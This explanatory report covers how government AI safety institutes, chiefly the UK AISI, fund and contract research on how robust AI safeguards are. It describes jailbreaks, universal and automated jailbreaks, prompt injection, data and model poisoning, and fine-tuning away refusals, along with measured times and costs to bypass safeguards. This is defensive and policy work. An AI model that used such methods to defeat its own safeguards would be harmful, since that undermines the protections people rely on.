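# Government AI safety institute funding for research on the robustness of AI safeguards

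## The institutes, and the research they pay others to do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their staff study how people could misuse a model and how easily they could get past its developer's safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar ones, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. Some governments also pay outside researchers, through the institutes or other agencies, to attack these safeguards and build better ones.

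### Safeguards and how people get around them

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from the system acting harmfully on its own. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a text message that poses as a parcel company and tricks the reader into entering card details. Safeguards are technical measures to prevent misuse. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, run a monitor that blocks harmful conversations, limit who may use the riskier functions, and fix weaknesses quickly once they are found.

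A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets the model to write the scam message anyway. If the same method also produces fake tax notices, bogus bank letters and most other kinds of fraud, it is a universal jailbreak, and the attacker doesn't need a new method for each request. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets the user of an AI system by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. When the system reads the text for the user, it follows those instructions and might, for example, send the user's card details to a stranger.

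Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot monitor conversations, enforce account limits, or recall a copy to fix it. Any safeguards must therefore be built into the parameters and withstand retraining meant to remove the model's refusals.

Safeguards robustness is how well protections hold when someone deliberately tries to defeat them. Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The results mean little without a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access and skill they have, and what harm would follow. A safeguard that stops a teenager with a free account may not stop a fraud gang with two programmers and a month to work on it.

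On present evidence, AI safeguards hold for a while and then give way. New York Times reporters watched the British institute's red team ask a chatbot about making anthrax. The chatbot declined, but eventually answered in detail after the team sent thousands of automated questions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but that the time its red team took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Those times are for one expert team. An amateur working alone would presumably take longer, though one who copied someone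 else's jailbreak would need almost no time.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is now called the UK AI Security Institute, and both names are abbreviated to AISI. AISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others and shares its findings with the developers, but it is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, listed its subjects as including cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

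Some of this testing measures capability. AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions on the public version of a model and set it hard tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. In safeguards testing, they leave the protections on and try to defeat them. A weak safeguard can lead to more harm when the model has more dangerous capabilities. DSIT reported that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent to around 50 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so a jailbreak of a 2025 model gave an attacker much more capability than a jailbreak of its predecessor had.

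AISI gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with developers, and the limits of this arrangement became clear in 2026. In April AISI was the only non-American government organisation with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By September no organisation outside the United States had access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to an AISI letter described in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Press reports also said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. AISI still had access to some models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed tests of the latest generation, including Google's Gemini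 4 Argon, though he did not name every model. A government programme that funds researchers to attack unreleased models therefore cannot guarantee them access to those models.

The institute changed its name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but DSIT announced a new criminal misuse team working jointly with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Countering misuse was thus one of AISI's main public aims three weeks later, in March 2025, when it opened its Challenge Fund, its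 main call for outside research proposals.

AISI belonged to DSIT until 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Earlier contracts and grants carry DSIT's name.

DSIT's last multi-year research and development plan, which runs to 2029/30, set aside £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four following years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described this as funding to maintain current operations and cautioned that all the plan's figures were a guide and might not match final spending. The government added £120 million in the autumn 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the sum without saying how many years it covers, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) also reported it from the Budget.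 If spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, it would raise the annual budget to £100 million. Until the government states the period, £60 million remains the latest firm annual figure.

The New York Times reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff and that the government's total backing is £360 million, which covers several years. The largest grant available from the Challenge Fund is £200,000, about 0.3% of a £60 million annual budget.

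### The American institute

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), dropping the word "safety" as Britain had. The department asked the centre to evaluate models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, but gave it no power to license them.

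The name has since changed again. An Associated Press report of 30 November 2026, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST has adopted the same term in its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), revised on 30 September 2026. The abbreviation US CAISI covers both the centre's 2025 name and its newer one.

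US CAISI receives about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That ratio is consistent with a British figure of £60 million for AISI's budget. It compares only the two institutes, not the two countries' spending on safeguards research, which other public agencies also fund.

### Why a testing institute pays outsiders

AISI pays outside teams to do some of its research partly because few people are good at breaking AI safeguards, and AI companies want to hire them too. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, but a government cannot count on many people doing the same. A contract lets AISI use a specialist team for a few months without recruiting anyone.

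Safeguard research also involves more methods and fields than about 100 employees, many of whom have other work to do, can cover. The different kinds of attack include plain conversation, algorithm-generated attacks and prompt injections hidden in documents. It takes a chemist or a biologist to judge whether a jailbroken answer would really help someone make a weapon, and a different expert to judge whether it would help a fraudster. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says more generally that collaboration with the research community is essential to developing new tools, evaluations and mitigations.

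When the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, it tells the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told The New York Times. AISI's home page says that it develops risk mitigations as well as testing them, but developers are responsible for building the safeguards on their commercial models. They have limited reason to publish their methods, and less to protect open-weight models that they do not make. Public money can pay a university group to develop a defence that anyone may adopt. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible test for research on defences, since a defence that a developer was about to build anyway needs no subsidy.

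The last reason is academic independence. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes the government's work on AI risks as rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies. An institute that depends on companies for access may hesitate, or appear to hesitate, to embarrass them. A university team that publishes under its own name has less reason to hold back. But it is only partly independent. Researchers with a Challenge Fund grant refine their proposal with an AISI sponsor, attend regular progress meetings, and may still need a developer's consent to attack its model.

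Outside research also has drawbacks. AISI staff must spend time choosing and supervising the projects, and outside researchers usually lack the early access to models that makes the institute's own testing valuable. Paying them makes the most sense when the work needs rare skill or long study and can use models already on the market.

### Grants and contracts

A grant is public money for research that the recipient proposes and carries out. A contract is public money for work that the government body specifies, such as a set of test questions, an attack tool or a report on one model's weaknesses. Governments normally invite competing bids for a contract. A contract given to a chosen supplier without a competition is called a direct award.

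Rights over the results usually depend on who specified the work. Grant recipients ordinarily own what they produce and expect to publish it. A government buyer ordinarily gets at least the right to use the results, and may also take ownership or forbid publication. The signed agreement determines the rights in each case, since neither pattern is a rule of law. In safeguards research, it helps for the two sides to agree on these rights before the work begins, because an academic who finds a new universal jailbreak will want to publish it, the developer will want time to fix it, and a security official may want nobody to see it.

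Grants and contracts can both tie payment to milestones, but a grant recipient has to show progress on its own plan, while a contractor has to deliver the specified product. Under a contract, the buyer typically pays when it accepts a deliverable, and a supplier who delivers nothing usable may go unpaid. A grant supports the cost of doing the research, whatever the research finds. Challenge Fund recipients receive their grants monthly in arrears, once they have reported against milestones, and the AI Security Institute considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases.

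It can also be unclear who specifies the work. AISI publishes the topics it wants to fund, and its research sponsors help shortlisted applicants rewrite their proposals, so a grant can end up close to what the institute would have ordered. It is still a grant because the idea remains the researcher's, and the researcher is responsible for carrying it out.

### Which money counts

For comparing programmes, safeguards funding means public money that a government body pays to outside researchers for work on attacks against AI systems or on safeguards against misuse. It excludes the salaries of an institute's own staff, including its red team. It also excludes AI developers' spending on their own products and private philanthropy, even when the research is similar. Work on AI systems that act harmfully on their own counts only if it also deals with an attacker.

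HM Treasury listed £120 million for AISI in the 2026 Budget package, but under this rule the money counts only once AISI pays it out for safeguards research. The £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative would use AI to detect biological threats and would strengthen medical countermeasures. That may protect people from the same harm as a good safeguard would, but it does not make a model harder to misuse. The initiative also comes with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not public money. A further £60 million goes to a procurement scheme covering both health care and "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". Some of that could buy safeguards research, but HM Treasury gave no split, so the relevant part could be anywhere from nothing to £60 million.

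Mixed programmes like that one are common, and the fairest way to count them is to include only the projects that meet the definition. Where a government publishes only a programme's total funding, that total is an upper limit on the programme's safeguards funding.

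## Working out which safeguards research a testing institute needs

A testing institute can work out what research it needs by comparing the time, money and skill an attacker would put into an attack with what it takes to get past the safeguards. The first estimate comes from the threat model and the second from tests. If the safeguards are too easy for that attacker to bypass and nobody knows how to make it harder, the institute needs a better defence. Often, though, nobody knows how hard it would be for that attacker, because the tests measured something else. The institute then needs a better measurement before anyone can judge the defence.

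The safeguards research an institute needs depends heavily on the attacker, so it has to choose which threats to focus on first. In October 2024 AISI prioritised the misuse of chemical, biological and offensive cyber capabilities, because the harm could be particularly large. It has since added criminal misuse, and it has bought some threat modelling from a company called Faculty.

### AISI's three challenges

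*How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a March 2025 blog post from AISI, divides the institute's technical work on safeguards into three challenges. AISI published a research agenda for the whole institute in May. The three challenges differ mainly in who the attacker is and how much of the system the attacker can access.

Defending hosted models against misuse is the most familiar safeguards problem. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or another company controls, and the attacker is usually a customer. Customers can type anything they like, but they cannot see the parameters or switch off the monitors. AISI notes that developers can use every layer of safeguards here, from refusal training to quick repairs. Some people have more access than a chat window gives. A developer may sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers retrain a copy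 of the model on their own data, and an employee may be able to get around every layer from the inside. The unanswered question is how much time and money a given attacker would need to get past all the layers together, and whether that is enough to make the attacker stop.

In third-party attacks, the user is innocent and the attacker controls material that the model takes in. A prompt injection needs very little access, since anyone can publish a web page that a model might read. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger. An attacker who can reach the parameter files can also tamper with them directly, which AISI calls model poisoning. AISI warns that such attacks could make an AI agent leak sensitive information, or could disable critical systems that depend on AI.

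Refusal training helps less here because the planted instruction may look harmless, such as a request to forward an email. Developers can screen training data, teach a model to give less authority to text from outside, and require the user's approval before an agent sends or deletes anything. But it is still unclear how a system can use a stranger's document as information without ever obeying it, or how the buyer of a model can tell that nobody has poisoned it. In October 2025 AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggested data poisoning could be easier than people previously believed.

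Limiting misuse of open-weight models is the hardest of the challenges, because the attacker has the parameters and can try attacks in private for as long as they like. Only the safeguards inside the model remain, and AISI warns that users can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Governments can also help society withstand misuse, for example by fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it. The research question is whether anyone can build a safeguard into the parameters that takes more resources to remove than an attacker will spend, and that leaves the model useful for everyone else.

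Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. In July 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If developers keep releasing open models at this pace, even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model may keep a cyber capability from attackers for only about half a year. Defenders can still use that time to prepare.

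### What AISI's own tests found

AISI published its first safeguards results in May 2024. Its researchers put two sets of harmful questions to unnamed leading models. One set came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and the other was private and covered capabilities of particular concern. The researchers asked each question plainly, then again using an attack they had written for that model. They tuned each attack on a small group of questions and measured it on others to check that it worked generally. An automated grader and human experts judged whether the model had complied.

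When the researchers asked without using an attack, most models refused most of the time, although one complied with up to 28 per cent of the private questions. Under attack, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question (90 to 100 per cent of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*). The researchers also found that the attack did not substantially reduce correct answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the jailbroken answers were probably accurate too.

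If every model fails a test almost completely, the test cannot distinguish a bad safeguard from a slightly better one. A compliance rate also does not show how hard the attack was to devise. AISI acknowledged some of these limits at the time, and wanted better measures of how plausible it was that users would find and use a given attack, more detailed models of the attackers, and tests of safeguards beyond the model's own training.

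By the end of 2025 AISI was instead measuring how much effort it took to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the earlier system to answer biological misuse requests. The later system took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well.

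The 40-fold improvement that DSIT announced comes from this comparison. It is real progress, but it is weak evidence of a general trend because it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The jailbreak score also does not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have understood them. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, which is plausible, but the report does not include a measurement of this.

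The same tests found much weaker protection elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, partly because developers build some monitors for one subject only. Some harmful requests worked without a jailbreak. Testers broke the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly.

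AISI compared AI models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. A funder therefore cannot assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

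In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attacks can be automated, hours of expert time become a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes, and computing time or the number of queries may be a better one. Such a technique also matters more if novices can obtain it, because they would no longer need an expert's skill.

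The 2025 report described early evidence that developers of open-weight models could prevent a model from learning dangerous skills by removing harmful material from its training data, but AISI thought it unclear how targeted or effective this was. In October 2026 AISI reported a test of this kind of filtering on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools rather than chatbots. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. At least for these models, the remaining research problem is how to make the effects last. On the same day AISI published a test of whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. This matters for hosted tools too, because restricting access achieves little if an attacker's coding agent can rebuild the tool.

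AISI has published much less data of this kind on third-party attacks. The safeguards chapter of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the hours experts took to find jailbreaks but no equivalent figure for prompt injection or poisoning, so a funder cannot tell from it whether defences against those attacks are improving.

### An outside measurement

AISI does not name the models in its published comparisons, so outsiders cannot use the results to see which developers are behind. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, names the models in its own comparisons. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyber-attacks. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining known techniques, and experts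 put together another 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one subject.

On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding one varies more than a hundredfold across the models, and they point out that an attacker stopped by one model can look for another.

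A model that scores zero may still be insecure, because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the technique AISI had used against the best-defended systems. They describe their standard as a minimum. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would presumably pay more, at least until somebody published a similar toolkit.

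Comparing successive versions of Grok helps in deciding what to fund. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other subjects they found a similar or larger number in the newer model. This agrees with AISI's finding that a defence built for biology may give little protection elsewhere.

The weaker models may not need new research. Timm and colleagues argue that developers could meet the minimum standard with methods that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. If that is right, a government would waste money paying a university to reinvent those methods. It would do better to fund regular, comparable tests that put pressure on lagging developers, and to reserve its defence grants for work on stopping attacks that defeat the strongest systems.

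### What would count as evidence that a safeguard works

Testers need an agreed method to produce comparable results, and none exists. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreement on how to judge whether these safeguards are effective, how to compare them across models, or how much stronger they should become as capabilities grow.

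AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, proposes a voluntary procedure for developers. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they are sufficient. That evidence can come from red teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks, and outside organisations should either produce it or check it. Because people keep finding new jailbreaks, the developer also needs a plan for repeating the tests. Finally, it explains in writing why all this is enough, shares the explanation with outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

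*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way for an imaginary developer to judge whether its evidence is enough. Three of the paper's six authors were AISI staff. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, with evidence for each claim. The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

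The central measurement is a "safeguard evasion cost curve". Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each red team member, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests the model has answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer without safeguards).

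The developer then has to turn hours into risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

R = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts expected in a year and D is the damage expected from each success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and s(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t. The developer works out R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R with no assistant at all. The difference, or uplift, is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper prints the wrong success curve in its formula for the no-assistant case, but its definitions make the meaning clear.)

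Safeguards lower the risk by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice would make Q requests a day to an unsafeguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get round the safeguards for r requests. If p is the success curve for the unsafeguarded model and q is the curve for the safeguarded one, then

q(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers and gets five a day, finishing in 20 days. If the safeguards add 30 days, the novice finishes in 50. Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year, that half last at least 20 days and a tenth last at least 50, and that anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 2 per cent chance of success. The model then predicts 0.2 successes a year without safeguards (20 × 0.5 × 0.02) and 0.04 with them (20 × 0.1 × 0.02). If 0.02 successes a year would have happened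 with no assistant, the safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from 0.18 to 0.02.

The result depends on how good the red team is. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for and who have at least the same resources, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer should pay them well for success and should not hire anyone who owns its shares, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate red team measures.

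The evidence also has to stay current after release, so the imaginary developer keeps testing and commits to fixing or restricting the model within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. A month was fast enough in a simulation where a universal jailbreak appeared after release. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to do the harmful work. The result would be quite different for a harm that takes a few days to carry out.

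Several parts of this argument rest on expert judgement because nobody has a better method. Experts judge whether the test requests represent what an attacker would ask, how many attempts to expect, how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed. Representative requests are especially hard to choose when there are many routes to harm, as with malicious software. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open question. They also want evaluations that are reliable but not so cautious that they raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

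Some of these gaps suit outside researchers better than others. A university can study how long people persist with a difficult task, or whether performance on one set of test questions predicts performance on another. Estimating how many people will attempt a biological attack next year is much harder, because such attempts are rare and the best information is probably secret. An intelligence agency is better placed to make that estimate, and a research grant would probably produce a figure that looks more precise than it is.

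### From a threat to a question worth funding

If the concern is a novice seeking biological help from a hosted model, an institute first needs to establish whether the model would help at all without safeguards. AISI compared two groups of non-experts writing laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, one using leading models and the other only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probabilities, so the size of the improvement depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 20 per cent had, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply about 54 per cent with a model. If only 5 per cent had, it would imply about 20 per cent. Writing a protocol is only part of the work, but in other AISI studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

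The assistance is therefore large enough to matter. To prevent it, developers train the model to refuse, use monitors to check requests and answers, and ban the accounts of people who keep trying. A single lapse may not help the novice much, because the work involves many questions. AISI's Xander Davies explained in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that universal jailbreaks matter because they let a user carry out harmful processes that need many exchanges with the model.

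The quantity to measure is E(r), the extra time a novice needs because of safeguards to get a given number of useful answers. AISI's published figures give only the time an expert needs to find one jailbreak. Using the expert's time instead is cautious because it makes safeguards look weaker against novices than they are, but nobody knows whether it is wrong by a factor of two or fifty. A developer could therefore restrict a useful model unnecessarily. An institute could fund research on how many hours a person with no relevant training needs to get a given number of useful answers from a safeguarded model, and how much that time falls once someone has published a jailbreak.

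A randomised trial could measure how much safeguards slow novices down. Researchers would recruit people with no training in the subject or in attacking AI systems and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would use a model without safeguards, the second would use the same model with safeguards, and the third would use the safeguarded model with a jailbreak from the internet. Everyone would try to get the same answers and be paid for each success. The first group would show how fast novices work without safeguards, which is Q. The extra time the second and third groups took would give E(r) without and with a ready-made jailbreak. A few expert red teamers should attempt the same task, so that AISI can use the ratio of their times to the novices' times to reinterpret the expert results it already has.

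Nobody should give volunteers real instructions for biological weapons, so the researchers would need a harmless substitute. For example, they could train an open-weight model and a set of monitors to treat cheesemaking as a forbidden subject, then ask volunteers to extract a detailed method for making a particular cheese. They also wouldn't need a developer's permission to attack its product. But a home-made safeguard may be easier to beat than a commercial one, so a developer's cooperation would make the results more realistic.

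Many novices will fail, and the researchers should record their times as "more than 20 hours" rather than drop them or treat them as having succeeded at the deadline. They should then use statistical methods designed for incomplete times, like those medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial. With three groups of 40 people, 20 hours each and £20 an hour, basic pay would come to £48,000. That would leave £152,000 of the maximum £200,000 Challenge Fund grant for bonuses, staff, computing and a security review. Novices may differ a great deal, so a small pilot would help show whether 40 per group is enough.

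The trial would replace a guess in the risk calculation with a measurement, and other teams could repeat it cheaply when safeguards change. It would not prove that a model is safe, because paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone who wants to hurt people, and a new automated attack could make the figures obsolete.

On the evidence so far, six pieces of research are worth paying for:

| Need | Why current work falls short | Output that would meet it |
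|---|---|---|
| The cost of evasion for novices | Published tests time experts | Evasion cost curves for novices and experts on the same safeguarded model, and the ratio between them |
| Test requests that represent a real threat | Developers rely on expert judgement to choose them | A secure set of requests for each threat, with harmless substitutes and a study of how well the substitutes predict results on the real set |
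| Strong defences outside biology | Protection for one subject often fails to carry over to others | An openly documented monitor for cyber or fraud requests, with red-team results and the rate at which it blocks legitimate users |
| Resistance to automated jailbreaks | An automated technique has beaten the best-defended systems | A defence that detects or slows automated attacks, with the attacker's cost before and after |
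| Protection against prompt injection and poisoning | Public trend figures cover jailbreaks, and poisoning may be easier than researchers thought | A test suite and a working defence for AI agents, plus a method for detecting poisoned models |
| Open-weight safeguards that survive retraining | Data filtering works on some models, but fine-tuning may undo it | A training method, with the data, computing time and money an attacker needs to undo it |

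## Buying attack and safeguards research by contract in the UK

AISI can pay contractors to attack AI models. In 2024 DSIT signed at least eight contracts for AISI that included research on attacks or safeguards. Together they were worth about £3.1 million, though part of that money paid for other work.

### When a contract is better than a grant

A contract suits research that AISI needs soon and can describe in advance. DSIT awarded £1,054,475 to Faculty, a London AI company, on 1 January 2024, and the work began ten days later (DSIT, 2024). It awarded a smaller contract to Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, on 15 January, and that work began two weeks later (DSIT, 2024). Any negotiation before the award would add to those times.

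Purchases through a list of approved suppliers took longer. Gray Swan's second contract began about seven weeks after the deadline for bids (DSIT, 2024), and a later Faculty contract began eight weeks after its deadline (DSIT, 2024). A contract with Pattern Labs, an American security company, took nearly fifteen weeks to start (DSIT, 2024).

Contracts can also be larger than the available grants. DSIT (2025) listed Challenge Fund grants of £50,000 to £200,000, while six of the eight contracts were worth more than £200,000. None of the six contracts with published dates was to run for more than nine months, and Gray Swan's first lasted eight weeks. A company with a team in place can take on such a short job, but a university group that has to recruit a researcher first probably cannot.

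Some results are also less useful, or more harmful, once they are public. Gray Swan's second contract required it to build "non-public" capture-the-flag scenarios, which are hacking exercises where the player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. If the solutions were online, a model might learn them in training and score well without having the skill being tested. A working jailbreak, if published, could help people misuse a model. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a plan for a new agreement with several suppliers, warned that bidders would hold material classified as official-sensitive and would need a government-backed certificate of basic cyber security.

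Contracts also let AISI staff steer the work from week to week, which is harder to do with a grant. This matters in attack research because the systems being attacked keep changing. If a developer fixes a weakness in October that a contractor found in September, AISI can move the team to something else.

AISI gives up some competition and publication when it buys research by contract. Without rival bids, it cannot tell whether another team would have done the work better or more cheaply. If the results stay private, other researchers cannot check or build on them, and another government may pay for the same work. Contractors also tend to study what the buyer asks them to, so contracts are a poor way to find attacks that nobody at AISI has thought of.

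Of the research needs that AISI's tests have exposed, a secure set of test requests is the best fit for a contract, because AISI can specify the subjects and has good reason to keep the requests secret. A training method that keeps safeguards in place when someone retrains an open-weight model is a better fit for a grant, because nobody can specify it yet and it will only help if developers can read about it. A trial of how long safeguards delay novices could be funded by either a contract or a grant. AISI could specify the design closely, but others would want the results, so a contract for it should include a right to publish.

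### How DSIT chose its suppliers

DSIT used two procedures for these contracts: direct award and call-off from a list.

A direct award needs a legal justification. DSIT most often cited regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which covers cases where "competition is absent for technical reasons". It did so in *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), the notice of a £255,600 award to Trail of Bits, a New York security company. DSIT added that only Trail of Bits could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons", but did not specify them.

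The same sentence, with the company's name changed, appears in three other DSIT documents. *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) records Pattern Labs' first contract, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* records an award to Turing Innovations, the Alan Turing Institute's trading company, and *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) covers a contract with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) gives the same reason for paying Faculty £487,325 to work for AISI's predecessor, the government's AI taskforce. That notice comes closest to an explanation because it mentions a "unique capability" of Faculty's, but it doesn't say what the capability is. In each of the five cases, DSIT received one tender and gave price as the award criterion.

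Between 1 January and 12 March 2024, DSIT signed contracts with three companies on the ground that each was the only possible supplier of its piece of safeguards work. Each claim may have been true, since AISI was a few months old and few companies attacked AI models as a business. The three claims are harder to accept together. The pieces of work may have differed in ways that the notices leave out, but outsiders cannot tell, including competitors who might have wanted to object.

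The newer rules require slightly more. In a notice for unrelated work on AI adoption, DSIT (2025) quoted the current test, which requires that only one supplier can do the job for technical reasons and that "there are no reasonable alternatives". Yet when DSIT (2025) paid the French organisation SaferAI £63,542.92 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk, its only explanation was "absence of competition for technical reason". A useful justification would name the capability, list the other suppliers that staff considered and explain why each fell short, all of which would fit in a paragraph without revealing any attack.

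In the second procedure, the call-off, DSIT buys from a list of suppliers that have already qualified. The list is a dynamic purchasing system for artificial intelligence (reference RM6200). "Dynamic" means new suppliers can apply to join while the system is running. The buyer can send its requirements to companies on the list and score their bids, which is much quicker than a full public tender.

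A call-off is not always competitive, though. Contracts Finder, one of the two government websites that carry these notices, describes the procedure as "a mini-competition or direct purchase". A closing date is also little evidence of competition, because DSIT gave closing dates for its direct awards too. For Faculty's £1,054,475 contract, the closing date and the award date were the same day, a bank holiday.

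In July 2025 DSIT chose Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a contract worth up to £5 million to study the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and scoring weights of 70 per cent for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value. DSIT gave no such numbers in its notices for the 2024 safeguards call-offs. The 18 bids suggest that by 2025 AISI could attract real competition for technical research, although a team that can test a model's hacking skill is not necessarily good at breaking its safeguards.

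DSIT also considered setting up a list of its own. Its January 2025 plan described a three-year agreement worth an estimated £19.5 million across nine fields, including "Red-Teaming and Safeguards". DSIT did not divide the sum between the fields and said it was not obliged to go ahead. It expected to publish a contract notice on 1 May 2025. AISI was still buying research through the existing AI list in July and August 2025.

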